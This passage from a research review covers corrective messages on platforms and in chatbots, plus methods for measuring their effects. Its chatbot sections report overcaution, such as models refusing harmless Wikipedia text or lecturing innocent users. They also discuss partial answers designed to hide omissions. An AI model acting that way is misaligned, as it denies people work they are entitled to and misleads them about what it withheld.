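A much larger study found no such improvement. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts between 2022 and 2024. It compared accounts whose posts got a public note with accounts that had similar posts but whose proposed notes stayed hidden, and measured the change in how much each group posted. A version of GPT judged which posts were misleading. The table gives the results for each account's first note.

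| Authors | Outcome | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Posts over four weeks | 0.1% fewer | 2.7% fewer to 2.6% more |
| All | Misleading posts over four days | 3.8% more | 0.7% fewer to 8.4% more |
| Most misleading quarter | Posts over four weeks | 10.2% more | 3.6% to 17.2% more |
| Most misleading quarter | Misleading posts over four weeks | 8.3% more | 0.9% to 16.2% more |

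The null results in the first two rows are precise enough to largely rule out a fall of more than about 3% in posting, or of more than about 1% in misleading posts, although the second figure covers only four days.

Later notes on an author's posts were no more effective than the first. This matters because about 36% of the noted accounts had more than one noted post, and those accounts received 76% of the notes. Authors who deleted the noted post did not detectably differ in their later posting from those who left it up.

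The rise among the most misleading quarter is weaker evidence of backlash than it first appears. The 8.3% increase in misleading posts is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and Chuai and colleagues (2026) call it suggestive. The misleading *share* of these users' posts did not detectably change, so they seem to have posted more of everything. Defiance could explain that, but so could a larger following. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which people with small followings often gained followers after receiving a note. A big news story might also lead someone to post more and make volunteers more likely to agree on a note. The researchers matched the two groups on many characteristics but acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of coincidence.

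The clearest increase, 11.9%, was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. Volunteers pay a lot of attention to politics, so some users may have moved to other subjects to avoid another note. But the study did not establish that these posts increased more than political or toxic ones did.

The study counted only original posts, so it would have missed any effect of notes on reposts. Such an effect is possible, because corrections in the trial by Mosleh and colleagues worsened what people retweeted but had no measurable effect on their original tweets. The study also left out accounts that had disappeared or become private by the time of data collection, so it provides little evidence on whether notes drive people off the platform.

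Notes can therefore reduce the reach of a misleading post without changing its author's behaviour. A platform that wants to change how authors behave would need to test another measure, such as a private message or a prompt before the next post.

### Warnings to people about to break the law

Warnings can also appear before someone does something illegal. Jeremy Prichard and his colleagues tested such warnings in Australia with "honeypot" websites, which look real but exist only to record what visitors do. They set up a men's fitness site and placed a fake advertisement for pornography among the real ones. Visitors who clicked on it were randomly assigned to go straight to the pornography site's landing page or to see a warning first. The researchers measured whether visitors then clicked "enter". Nobody saw any pornography, because there was no site behind the landing page.

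The first trial (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*) had 419 participants in five groups. The advertisement offered "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. In the control group, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 50% of those who saw a warning about police monitoring or the criminal law.

The second trial, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), used an advertisement that promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning filled the screen and read, "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18." One version added a nine-second cartoon of a man uploading a picture and being arrested. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 528 people clicked on the advertisement.

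| Group | Tried to enter |
|---|---|
| No warning | 60% |
| Text warning | 43% |
| Text warning with cartoon | 38% |

The warnings clearly reduced entry, but the cartoon's extra five points could easily be due to chance if the groups were about the same size.

These are unusually large effects for a corrective message, and nobody in the trials knew that researchers were watching. CrimeSolutions, a website of the US Department of Justice, rates such warnings "Effective" based on more than one study. But the trials do not show why the warnings worked. The control group met no obstacle, while everyone else had to get past a full-screen message. Some people may have feared arrest, while others may have lost interest because the site took an extra click to reach. Including a comparison group that saw a blank page with a "continue" button would have helped to separate these explanations.

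Most participants were also probably young men who had come to read about fitness and clicked on an advertisement out of curiosity. People who set out to find abuse material may be much harder to deter. Clicking "enter" was not itself an offence, and the second trial did not measure who would have uploaded a picture, or of whom. Both trials ended at the landing page, so people who turned back may have looked for similar material on another site.

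### The warning and chatbot on Pornhub

The pornography site Pornhub has tried warning people whose searches suggest an interest in child abuse material. Its owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. From early 2021, anyone in the United Kingdom who searched for a banned term saw a warning that child abuse material is illegal, with details of Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline for people worried about their own behaviour. In March 2022 Pornhub added a simple chatbot, which gave prepared answers and directed people to the helpline.

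Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, examined data up to August 2023. The number of searches that triggered the warning fell by a statistically significant amount over the period. Most sessions that triggered it did so only once, and people who saw it more than once tended to make ordinary searches afterwards. The evaluators concluded that the project had a clear deterrent effect.

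The data are consistent with the warning reducing searches but do not establish that it did. No figures exist from before the warning began, and the evaluation had no control group, so the searches might have been falling already. The warning may also have deterred fewer people than it seems, because some people trigger it by accident or with an ambiguous phrase and would probably not have repeated the search anyway.

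Aylo used a tracking cookie to identify sessions, not individual people. The cookie could last for months but would disappear if the user cleared the browser's history. Someone who saw the warning, deleted the cookie and searched again would count as one success and one new session. People anxious to hide what they are looking for seem especially likely to do this.

Users may also have taken their searches to other websites, which the evaluation could not detect because its data came from Pornhub, the helpline and the chatbot. Or they could have stayed on Pornhub and learned to avoid the banned words. Either response would look the same as deterrence in Pornhub's figures. The WIRED headline *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* went well beyond the evidence. There were about 4.4 million warnings, but nobody knows how many people received them or how many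 stopped searching.

Even the number of warnings is uncertain, because one source recorded about 2.2 million sessions after the chatbot's launch and another recorded about 2.8 million. The total of 4.4 million is based on the lower figure, while the evaluation's account of the chatbot uses the higher one.

The referrals are easier to interpret. The chatbot was displayed about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for more information, or about six per 10,000 displays. It led directly to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, and the helpline identified 46 chatbot users, who contacted it at least 68 times in total. These numbers are tiny as a share of the warnings, but a message that costs almost nothing to display led some people to seek help with a serious problem.

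The chatbot itself may have contributed little. Referrals from it declined over time, and some of the conversations the evaluators read went badly. Pornhub switched it off for four weeks in July 2023 and left the warning in place, but the warning's wording had changed twice in the previous two months, so the evaluators could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the new wording.

### Quarantined communities on Reddit

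Reddit sometimes "quarantines" an entire community. Users who try to visit it see a warning page about its content and must choose to continue. According to *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025), Reddit also removes the community from feeds, search results and recommendations, and requires visitors to log in.

*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) studied two such communities: r/TheRedPill, which was notorious for misogyny, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Fewer newcomers joined each community after the quarantine. Posting fell substantially in r/TheRedPill, more than in comparable communities, but not in r/The_Donald. Existing members did not change their behaviour, and misogynistic language in r/TheRedPill did not significantly decline.

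The warning page is probably not the main reason for the fall in newcomers. The quarantine also removed most of the ways to find the community by chance, and people seldom join a community they never come across. To measure the effect of the page alone, Reddit would have to leave a community in its search results and show the warning to a random half of visitors.

Russo and colleagues asked whether quarantines prompt people to leave a movement. They studied r/exredpill, a support community for people trying to give up the ideas promoted in r/TheRedPill and similar forums. They found little evidence that participation there rose after quarantines in 2018 and 2020. When Reddit later banned two of the forums, activity in r/exredpill rose by 88.4% after one ban and 64.5% after the other.

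The contrast suggests that committed members click through a warning and carry on, whereas a ban forces them to go elsewhere. Some went to a support group. Earlier research that Russo and colleagues cite found that others moved to less regulated platforms, where their views may have become more extreme.

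## Chatbots that refuse or lecture their users

When an AI chatbot corrects its user, it often refuses a request at the same time. This makes the user's reaction hard to interpret, because an angry user may resent the criticism or just the refusal.

### The parts of a chatbot's reply

People may have different reasons for asking a chatbot how to find out who runs an anonymous social network account. The woman who posted about the cycle lane might ask because the account keeps threatening her and she wants to report its owner. The man who insulted her might ask because the account mocked him and he wants to frighten its owner. If neither explains why they are asking, the chatbot receives the same request from both.

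A corrective reply can do up to four things: withhold the answer, give a reason, rebuke the user and offer an alternative. All four replies below withhold the answer, and the last three each add one more of these elements.

| Parts | Reply |
|---|---|
| Withholding only | "I can't help with that." |
| Withholding and a reason | "I can't help identify the owner, because people sometimes use that information to harass others." |
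| Withholding and a rebuke | "I can't help with that. It's wrong to expose people, and you should respect their privacy." |
| Withholding and an alternative | "I can't help identify the owner, but I can show you how to save evidence of abuse and report the account." |

The alternative gives the woman much of what she needs and is of little use to the man, so the chatbot can offer it without guessing which of them is asking. The chatbot would have to guess before giving the rebuke, which is a reasonable enough response to the man's plan but lectures the woman about respect while somebody else is threatening her.

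A chatbot can also rebuke a user or offer an alternative without openly refusing. It might answer the question and add a warning not to misuse the answer, or describe online anonymity in general terms without mentioning that it has left out the method.

A chatbot's reasons for refusing are hard to separate from rebukes. If it says that people use such information for harassment, it is describing consequences, but some readers would still take the statement as an accusation. An experiment could measure the effect of a rebuke alone only by keeping the rest of the reply the same, and most of the studies below changed several parts at once.

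### How people rate different refusals

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, one on requests that a chatbot was unable to fulfil and one on requests that its policies restricted. They compared a brief denial with three longer styles, which they called factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

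*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of reply in a study of 480 Americans, who together rated 3,840 replies. Each participant got a neutral question to ask and a motive to imagine. For example, the question might request classic jokes, and the motive might be to compile a light-hearted book or to find jokes that could offend particular groups. Participants then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the study's regression results.

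| Reply | Willing to use the chatbot again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer, general and with no mention of a refusal | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Adding a reason to a flat refusal helped about as much as adding an alternative, and a partial answer helped about twice as much as either. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend partial answers.

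In the last column, participants rated partial answers about as transparent as refusals with a reason, although the researchers had designed the partial answers to be vague and to conceal that anything was missing. Participants may not have noticed the omission. Each participant saw only one partial answer, so the study can't show what happens when people rely on such answers or start to recognise them.

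The questions were deliberately innocuous, such as "How do vaccines work?", which probably also made refusals look worse than they would elsewhere. Even a participant imagining a dishonest speech about vaccines saw a chatbot refuse to give information found in any encyclopaedia.

The study contains better evidence on false alarms than its text suggests. Its coefficients, added together, imply that people with an innocent motive reacted more negatively to refusals than people with a malicious one, although Zheng and colleagues write the opposite. After a flat refusal, people with an innocent motive were about 0.65 points less willing to use the chatbot again than people with a malicious one. The gap was about 0.6 points when the refusal came with a reason, 0.3 when it came with an alternative and 0.1 for partial answers.

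The confusion comes from the statistical model, which includes the motive, the kind of reply and whether the chatbot refused the right person. The first two determine the third, so the separate coefficients are meaningful only when added together. The totals suggest that people dislike a refusal more when they have done nothing to deserve it, and that a partial answer removes most of this difference.

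Low ratings do not show that a refusal was a mistake, however. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 replies from an AI system. Some replies were correct, some were false and, for most groups, some were refusals. The system refused because it lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. They may well prefer harmful answers to refusals too.

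Nahar and colleagues also found that giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, made people more satisfied with refusals when these were rare but not when they were frequent. People rated the answers the system did give as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

### Criticism with nothing withheld

Cox and colleagues found in an experiment that blunt advice from a chatbot caused more reactance than polite advice. In research on refusals, users may be angry because they didn't get what they asked for. This chatbot withheld nothing, so any anger had to come from the advice itself.

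The 158 participants each imagined two situations in which they were about to go against a recommendation. In one, for instance, a person with high blood pressure had decided to eat more healthily but now wanted a large fast-food meal. GPT-4o then responded in one of three styles. The direct style told people what they should and should not do. The polite style made a suggestion and left the choice to them. In the third style, which the researchers call "verbal leakage", the chatbot voiced disapproval as if by accident and then corrected itself, as in "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean…".

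| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, out of 7 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom, out of 7 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness, out of 7 | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers describing no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

Average anger was low even in the direct group, but some participants described defiance. One said the chatbot "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that its advice was correct. Others wanted to "rebel" or called the chatbot condescending. Reactance theory predicts these boomerang effects, although the participants were only describing what they would do in an imagined situation.

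Verbal leakage, in which the chatbot softened a criticism after making it, caused about as much anger and sense of threat as the direct style. Some participants enjoyed it and compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend, while others felt shamed.

Politeness may not fully explain the polite chatbot's success. Its published examples often include a reason, such as protecting the planet, while the direct examples just give orders. The polite style also included phrases such as "I respect your choice", which restore the freedom that reactance theory is concerned with. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier study by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening than either a direct or a polite request alone, and complied more, when it was followed by a reminder that they were free to refuse. A chatbot that gives advice can easily add such a reminder, but it would sound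 hollow after a refusal, because the chatbot has just taken the choice away.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

People who talk to a chatbot about their mental health have more at stake than people who want a joke or a recipe. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental-health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal when seeking support, and many of the scenarios the researchers presented came from online complaints. The study therefore helps explain how refusals can hurt users, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

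One user felt shame when a chatbot replied that it couldn't talk about a subject or that she had brought up something inappropriate. Another mentioned that one drink now made him tired, though he could have a couple without getting tired when he was young. The chatbot answered that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He already knew he could see a doctor and felt infantilised.

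That second reply states a limit and offers an alternative, both of which users in the larger studies seemed to like, and it contains no rebuke. The man took it as an insult because the chatbot had misunderstood what he was doing. Some smokers similarly felt attacked by cigarette warning labels that only described health risks. Removing moral language from a chatbot's refusals would not prevent this kind of offence, but understanding the request better might.

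Several users preferred wording that attributed the problem to the system. One praised the companion app Replika for replying, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This is gentler than calling a subject inappropriate, but it would be misleading if the company had chosen to make the subject off limits. A reply could be both kind and accurate if it attributed the limit to the company's rules.

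The interviews also give some reason to doubt partial answers. The woman who had felt shame came to prefer open refusals to gentle changes of subject. Once she had learned to recognise the standard phrases, she found the gentle version "camouflaged" and harder to understand, whereas she could at least tell from an open refusal that something she had written had triggered it. Hers is only one case, but it shows how a style that does well in a single exchange could do worse over months of use.

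The professionals rated refusals somewhat more favourably than the users did, giving them an average of 4.07 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), compared with 3.64 from users. Both groups together rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the immediate effects (4.07 against 3.49). One user who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help later decided that it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so the advice was easier for him to follow than for users who could not get care or feared that a crisis line would send the police.

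Therapists sometimes upset their clients by setting limits too, but they can usually work on the relationship afterwards. One professional doubted that a chatbot could do the same. One user switched to Gemini, Google's chatbot, after repeated refusals from ChatGPT in a conversation about spiritual practices.

### How often models condemn the request

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, examined what refusals contain. They sent 200 harmful requests to 12 models, four of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning. The models answered about 77% of the requests with a written refusal. In 70% of the refusals, the main reason given was ethical or legal, such as the harm the request could do. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% claimed the model was unable to comply.

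The table shows the results without extended reasoning, as percentages of each model's refusals.

| Model | No reason | Apology | Called the request wrong | Offered other help | Gave other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 92 | 94 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 23 | 40 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 (OpenAI) | 9 | 4 | 61 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 1 | 40 | 88 | 76 | 42 |
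| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 | 0 | 78 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4 | 1 | 82 | 71 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 5 | 4 | 91 | 13 | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 10 | 25 | 78 | 56 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 77 | 0 | 11 | 33 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 68 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 7 | 14 | 84 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 18 | 61 | 72 | 52 | 45 |

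Li and colleagues counted any reply that presented the request as wrong, including by calling it harmful or illegal, so the high figures in the middle column do not mean that most refusals were lectures. "I can't help with that because it's illegal" would qualify, but many users would take it as a reason rather than a rebuke. The requests were also far from borderline. One asked where to stab somebody to paralyse them, and even a tactful person would probably express disapproval of that. The rates for the question about the anonymous account could be much lower.

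Comparisons between models are also approximate because each model refused a different set of requests. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 183 refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only 110, partly because Google's filters blocked some requests before the model could reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the test.

OpenAI's refusals changed the most. GPT-4o typically only apologised, which is close to the brief denial that Wester's participants disliked. GPT-5.3 rarely apologised, usually offered to help with something else and called the request wrong in 61% of its refusals. The study did not involve any users, so it can't show whether the extra help or the extra judgement matters more to them. In 2025, Claude models were already condemning most of the requests they refused.

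Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tended to start with an apology but then escalate to moral judgement.

Around 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm still called the request wrong, which is the clearest cause for concern. People who ask about harming themselves may already be deeply ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Models expressed more sympathy in these conversations than in others, but sympathy can also imply an accusation. When asked about paralysing someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that a user with thoughts of harming others should see a mental-health professional. This might help somebody with violent urges, but it would seem odd to a user researching a crime novel.

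### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The version dated 27 October 2025 treats harmful instructions as a conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, the model should follow instructions unless they fall into categories that "require refusal or safe completion".

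A safe completion meets the user's underlying need but omits the dangerous details. Li and colleagues trace the argument for this approach to a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues. Asked about the anonymous account, the chatbot might explain how to preserve evidence, how to report threats and how the police can request an account holder's details, but not how to unmask the owner. It would give the woman and the man the same answer, so it would not have to decide which of them deserved a rebuke.

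Safe completions resemble the partial answers in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but the chatbot can be specific and say openly that it has left out the method. Users might like this less than an answer that hides the omission, since it reminds them that they did not get everything they wanted, but they would be less likely to mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

The results from Li and colleagues fit a move in this direction. GPT-4o gave substantive help of another kind in only 7% of its refusals, compared with 66% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-5.3. The three models supplied part of what the user had asked for about equally often, in seven, eight and nine of the 200 requests. So for plainly harmful requests, the newer models mostly offered something safer instead of a partial answer.

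*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against the companies' own published rules, including some about avoiding judgemental refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution, its list of principles for Claude, 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time. OpenAI's models tended to be better at avoiding judgemental refusals. This agrees with the later figures from Li and colleagues, in which GPT-5.3 condemned requests less often than either of the newer Claude models.

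Each company's own model judged whether its replies followed the rules, which weakens the audit's main scores, especially on tone. A model that has learned to treat a phrase as polite will both use it and rate it as acceptable. Ratings from the people who receive the replies would better test whether a refusal sounds judgemental.

### The case for speaking up

A chatbot that never expresses disapproval could also do harm. If the man says he wants the account owner's name so he can frighten her, and the chatbot changes the subject without comment, he might conclude that his plan is unremarkable. Li and colleagues recommend that models avoid validating harmful intentions, but also warn against condescension.

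Whether people take silence as approval is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues argue that a chatbot's behaviour shapes what users consider ethical, because the kind of reply strongly predicted how ethically appropriate participants found that reply. But participants were asked about the reply itself, so their answers naturally depended on it. The result does not show that anybody changed their mind about the plan they were imagining.

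There is better evidence that some people want more than a bare "no". In the same study, adding a reason to a flat refusal raised its ratings for ethical appropriateness by 0.9 points out of 7 and for transparency by 1.5. A few of Cox's participants found the polite chatbot too soft, including one who had expected it to "call out" a bad habit. Others liked how the chatbot with verbal slips held them to account. Cox and colleagues also cite Mott and colleagues, who found that people generally thought robots should respond to inappropriate requests directly and formally.

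Giving a reason also lets users correct a misunderstanding. If the chatbot explains that it is worried about harassment, the woman can reply that she is the one being harassed and ask for help with that. Users in the mental-health study wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before refusing. But the man can tell the same story as the woman, so a clarifying question works best when the answer affects how the chatbot helps and doesn't give the user access to something dangerous.

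Rebuking a user is harder to justify than giving a reason, because the chatbot must also be right about morality and about the user. Li and colleagues cite research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get round a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. In the mental-health study, ChatGPT told a user who asked about a prayer ritual that it could not break curses for her. She had not asked it to, and she blamed the response on Western assumptions about religion.

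A chatbot can object without judging the user, for example by pointing out that a stranger turning up at a woman's home would terrify her. Objecting seems most justified when the user has announced a plan to hurt somebody, because the chatbot no longer has to guess the user's intent. The objection may not persuade the user, but it keeps the chatbot from appearing to approve and is less likely to insult the user than a verdict on their character.

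### How far the evidence from platforms applies

Deleting an insult from a platform helps the person it was aimed at, even if the person who wrote it learns nothing. A private chat has no audience, and usually no victim is present. Withholding dangerous information can still protect people outside the conversation, but adding a rebuke protects them only if it changes what the user does next. In the private chatbot conversations on Reddit described earlier, some users expressed remorse but their behaviour did not measurably change, which is a reason to expect little from a sentence or two of disapproval.

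Two possible explanations for why corrections work on platforms also seem weaker in a private chat. There are no other community members to show disapproval, and an ordinary refusal carries no strike or suspension, so most users have little to fear from repeating the request. Corrections that work by informing users should carry over better, because someone who didn't realise that a request was risky can learn this from a chatbot as easily as from a removal notice, and can ask questions about it.

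An impersonal tone may have opposite effects in Reddit moderation and chatbot conversations. Zhou and colleagues suggested that Reddit users accept removals by bots more readily because the messages feel like routine enforcement. In the mental-health interviews, users were hurt when a warm conversation suddenly turned into standard phrases, and one described it as losing a friend. An hour of sympathetic conversation with a chatbot leads users to expect a warmth they do not expect from AutoModerator, so a refusal in the same tone as the rest of the conversation would probably be less jarring.

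Chatbots sometimes wrongly refuse people who came for help. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce text from Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. If refusals were spread evenly, a person who made 20 such requests would have a 21% chance of at least one refusal at the lower rate and a 55% chance at the higher rate.

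Refusals cluster by topic. GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September 2025, so people interested in that subject would have met refusals while most others noticed nothing. Asking a model to repeat an encyclopaedia is unusual, and refusal rates for ordinary questions could be higher or lower. Still, users do nothing wrong by asking for Wikipedia's text. Refusing them is a mistake, and adding a rebuke would also insult them.

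Users who are refused can also rephrase the request or take it to another company's chatbot. Rephrasing is often sensible, even though it looks like evasion. The woman clears up a misunderstanding when she adds that the account is threatening her. A company that counts rephrased requests would record this as the same event as the man inventing a threat to get round a safeguard. Polite refusals may not reduce repeated attempts, since research by Johnson and colleagues, also cited by Cox and colleagues, found that polite wording in a refusal to a friend did not necessarily stop people from asking again.

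Switching chatbots is easier than leaving a social network, which means losing friends and followers. The company whose chatbot refused also cannot see the switch. In OpenAI's records, a person who moved from ChatGPT to Gemini could look like someone who accepted the refusal and dropped the subject. So would a person who found a harmful method elsewhere.

The studies' main limitation is that they did not observe what users did after a refusal, and these possibilities make it more serious. Zheng, Nahar and their colleagues collected ratings, Cox and colleagues collected intentions in imagined situations, and Tang and colleagues relied on what people remembered. Even "willingness to use the chatbot again" was something people stated seconds after reading a reply. Research on cigarette warnings found that people can resent a message and still act on it, and a chatbot's users could similarly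 approve of a tactful refusal and then get what they wanted from another model. To find out, researchers would need to randomly vary the parts of the reply and follow the users afterwards.

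## How to measure effects on later conduct

The effect of a corrective message on later conduct is the difference in violations, over a stated period, between users randomly assigned to get the message and users randomly assigned not to:

effect = (violations in the message group ÷ users assigned to it) − (violations in the control group ÷ users assigned to it)

A negative number means the message reduced violations. Researchers can instead measure reoffending as a yes-or-no outcome by counting the users who committed at least one violation.

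Both groups include everyone assigned to them, even people who closed the app before the message appeared or left the site the next day. If only half the users read the message, and it makes those readers 4 percentage points less likely to reoffend, the measured effect is 2 points, which is what the platform would gain by sending it. Dropping the people who ignored the message would also spoil the comparison, because the control group received no message and similar people could not be identified and dropped from it.

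The period for measuring later conduct has to start at a moment that occurs in both the treatment and control groups. For a reconsideration prompt, that moment is when a user writes something that qualifies for one, whether or not the prompt appears. On Roblox, Gleason and colleagues started measuring when a suspension began rather than when it ended, because users with a second account could keep playing and misbehaving during the suspension.

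### Why flagged users improve anyway

Suppose that 90% of a site's users break a rule in 5% of weeks, while the other 10% break one in half of all weeks, and that nobody ever changes. In a given week, 9.5% of users break a rule: 4.5% from the large group and 5% from the small one. The chance that one of these users breaks a rule again the next week is

(4.5% × 0.05 + 5% × 0.5) ÷ 9.5% ≈ 29%

People picked out for an unusually bad week tend to have a more ordinary one afterwards, an effect called regression to the mean. A platform that warned all of them could therefore report that 71% stopped offending the next week, even if the message did nothing.

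Comparing warned users with everyone else produces the opposite error. Only about 7% of the users who behaved well this week will break a rule next week, so the warning would seem to make people nearly four times as likely to offend. Randomly choosing which flagged users receive a message avoids both errors, since 29% of each group would reoffend.

A before-and-after comparison can show an improvement that the message didn't cause, and the size of this false improvement depends on what triggers the message. If the platform waits until a user has offended two weeks in a row, it mostly catches habitual offenders, and 46% of them will offend in the third week. The comparison would then make a gentle warning for first offences look better than a suspension for second offences, even if neither had any effect.

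Trials can also enroll people at an unusually active moment. In their Nextdoor trials, Grüning and Katsaros enrolled members when they visited, so everyone was active on the first day and activity then fell in both the treatment and control groups. Without the control group, Nextdoor's filter would have appeared to drive people away immediately.

### When a message drives people out

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 flagged users, 300 would reoffend without a message. A message makes 100 of those 300 leave and has no effect on anyone else. Of the 900 users who stay, 200 reoffend, or 22%. The control group's rate is 30%, so the message seems to have improved behaviour, although no one who stayed behaves differently.

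If the message instead drove out 100 of the 700 people who would have behaved well, the rate among those left would rise to 33%. Again, nobody's conduct would have changed, but the rise would look like a boomerang effect.

Counting everyone assigned gives 20% in the first case and 30% in the second. Both figures are accurate for the site, but readers can't tell from them that violations fell in the first case because offenders left. A trial should therefore report departures alongside violations.

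This choice made a large difference in the Post Guidance trial on Reddit. The 17.7% rise in removals by human moderators, described earlier, covers only people who submitted a post, and the guidance had discouraged some people from posting. Among everyone assigned, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a rise of 2.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

Rates and totals can also move in opposite directions when people use a site less. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) reports an experiment that replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. These users received no corrective message, but they did react to losing something they liked. They spent 35% less time on the platform and shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but their shares per toxic post seen rose by 18%. Researchers should decide before a trial whether to judge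 success by the total or the rate, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose whichever looks better.

### Putting bounds on what missing users would have done

When researchers count violations on a site, a user who has left counts as zero. That zero does not show whether the message changed the user's behaviour, because they may be insulting people elsewhere. Some users' records also disappear because they delete their accounts or make them private. Researchers cannot recover the missing information, but they can calculate how much it could change the results.

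Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 users to each group. Four weeks later, 800 of the control group are still there and 240 of them have reoffended. In the message group, 770 remain and 208 have reoffended. Researchers could estimate the message's effect in three ways:

| Method | Assumption | Effect on reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the users who remain | Those who left were just like those who stayed | 3.0 points lower |
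| Worst-case bounds | None | Between 23.2 points lower and 19.8 points higher |
| Lee bounds | The message never persuades anyone to stay | Between 0.3 and 4.2 points lower |

*Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes worst-case bounds for a yes-or-no outcome, which researchers get by filling in the missing answers as all yes or all no. In the most favourable case for the message, none of the 230 people missing from its group reoffended and all 200 missing from the control group did, giving reoffending rates of 20.8% and 44%. The least favourable case reverses this and gives 43.8% and 24%. These bounds are valid but often too wide to be useful. Here the bounds on the message's effect are 43 percentage points apart, which is the sum of the two groups' missing shares.

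The economist David Lee proposed much narrower bounds in 2009. Suppose that a message may drive people out but never keeps anyone who would otherwise have left. Then the 770 people who stayed despite the message would also have stayed without it. The 800 who stayed in the control group must include about 770 who would have stayed either way and about 30 who would have left if sent the message.

Nobody knows which 30 they are. If all of them reoffended, the rate among the other 770 is 210 ÷ 770, or 27.3%. If none did, it is 240 ÷ 770, or 31.2%. Subtracting each figure from the message group's 27.0% gives bounds of −0.3 and −4.2 percentage points. In groups this small, chance would add several points of uncertainty at each end.

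Lee bounds apply only to people who would have stayed whether or not they received the message. They also assume that the message doesn't make some people leave and others stay, which *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) sets out formally. A corrective message could violate this assumption, because a warning might annoy one person into leaving and persuade another, who was about to quit, to stay by showing that somebody enforces the rules.

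Platforms often randomise separately within groups such as newcomers and regulars, which makes the comparison more precise. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) shows how to calculate Lee bounds for such experiments.

Reported Lee bounds need checking. In Kalra's experiment, 3.0% of the control group left the platform, and the share was 0.6 points higher among users with random feeds. Kalra describes the bounds as tight, but among the users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment, they run from 8.6 fewer toxic posts shared per user to 0.26 fewer. Similar users in the control group shared only 0.7 toxic posts on average. A 0.6-point difference in departures could not produce a bound as large as 8.6, so the calculation probably contains a mistake.

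### When the same classifier triggers the message and scores the result

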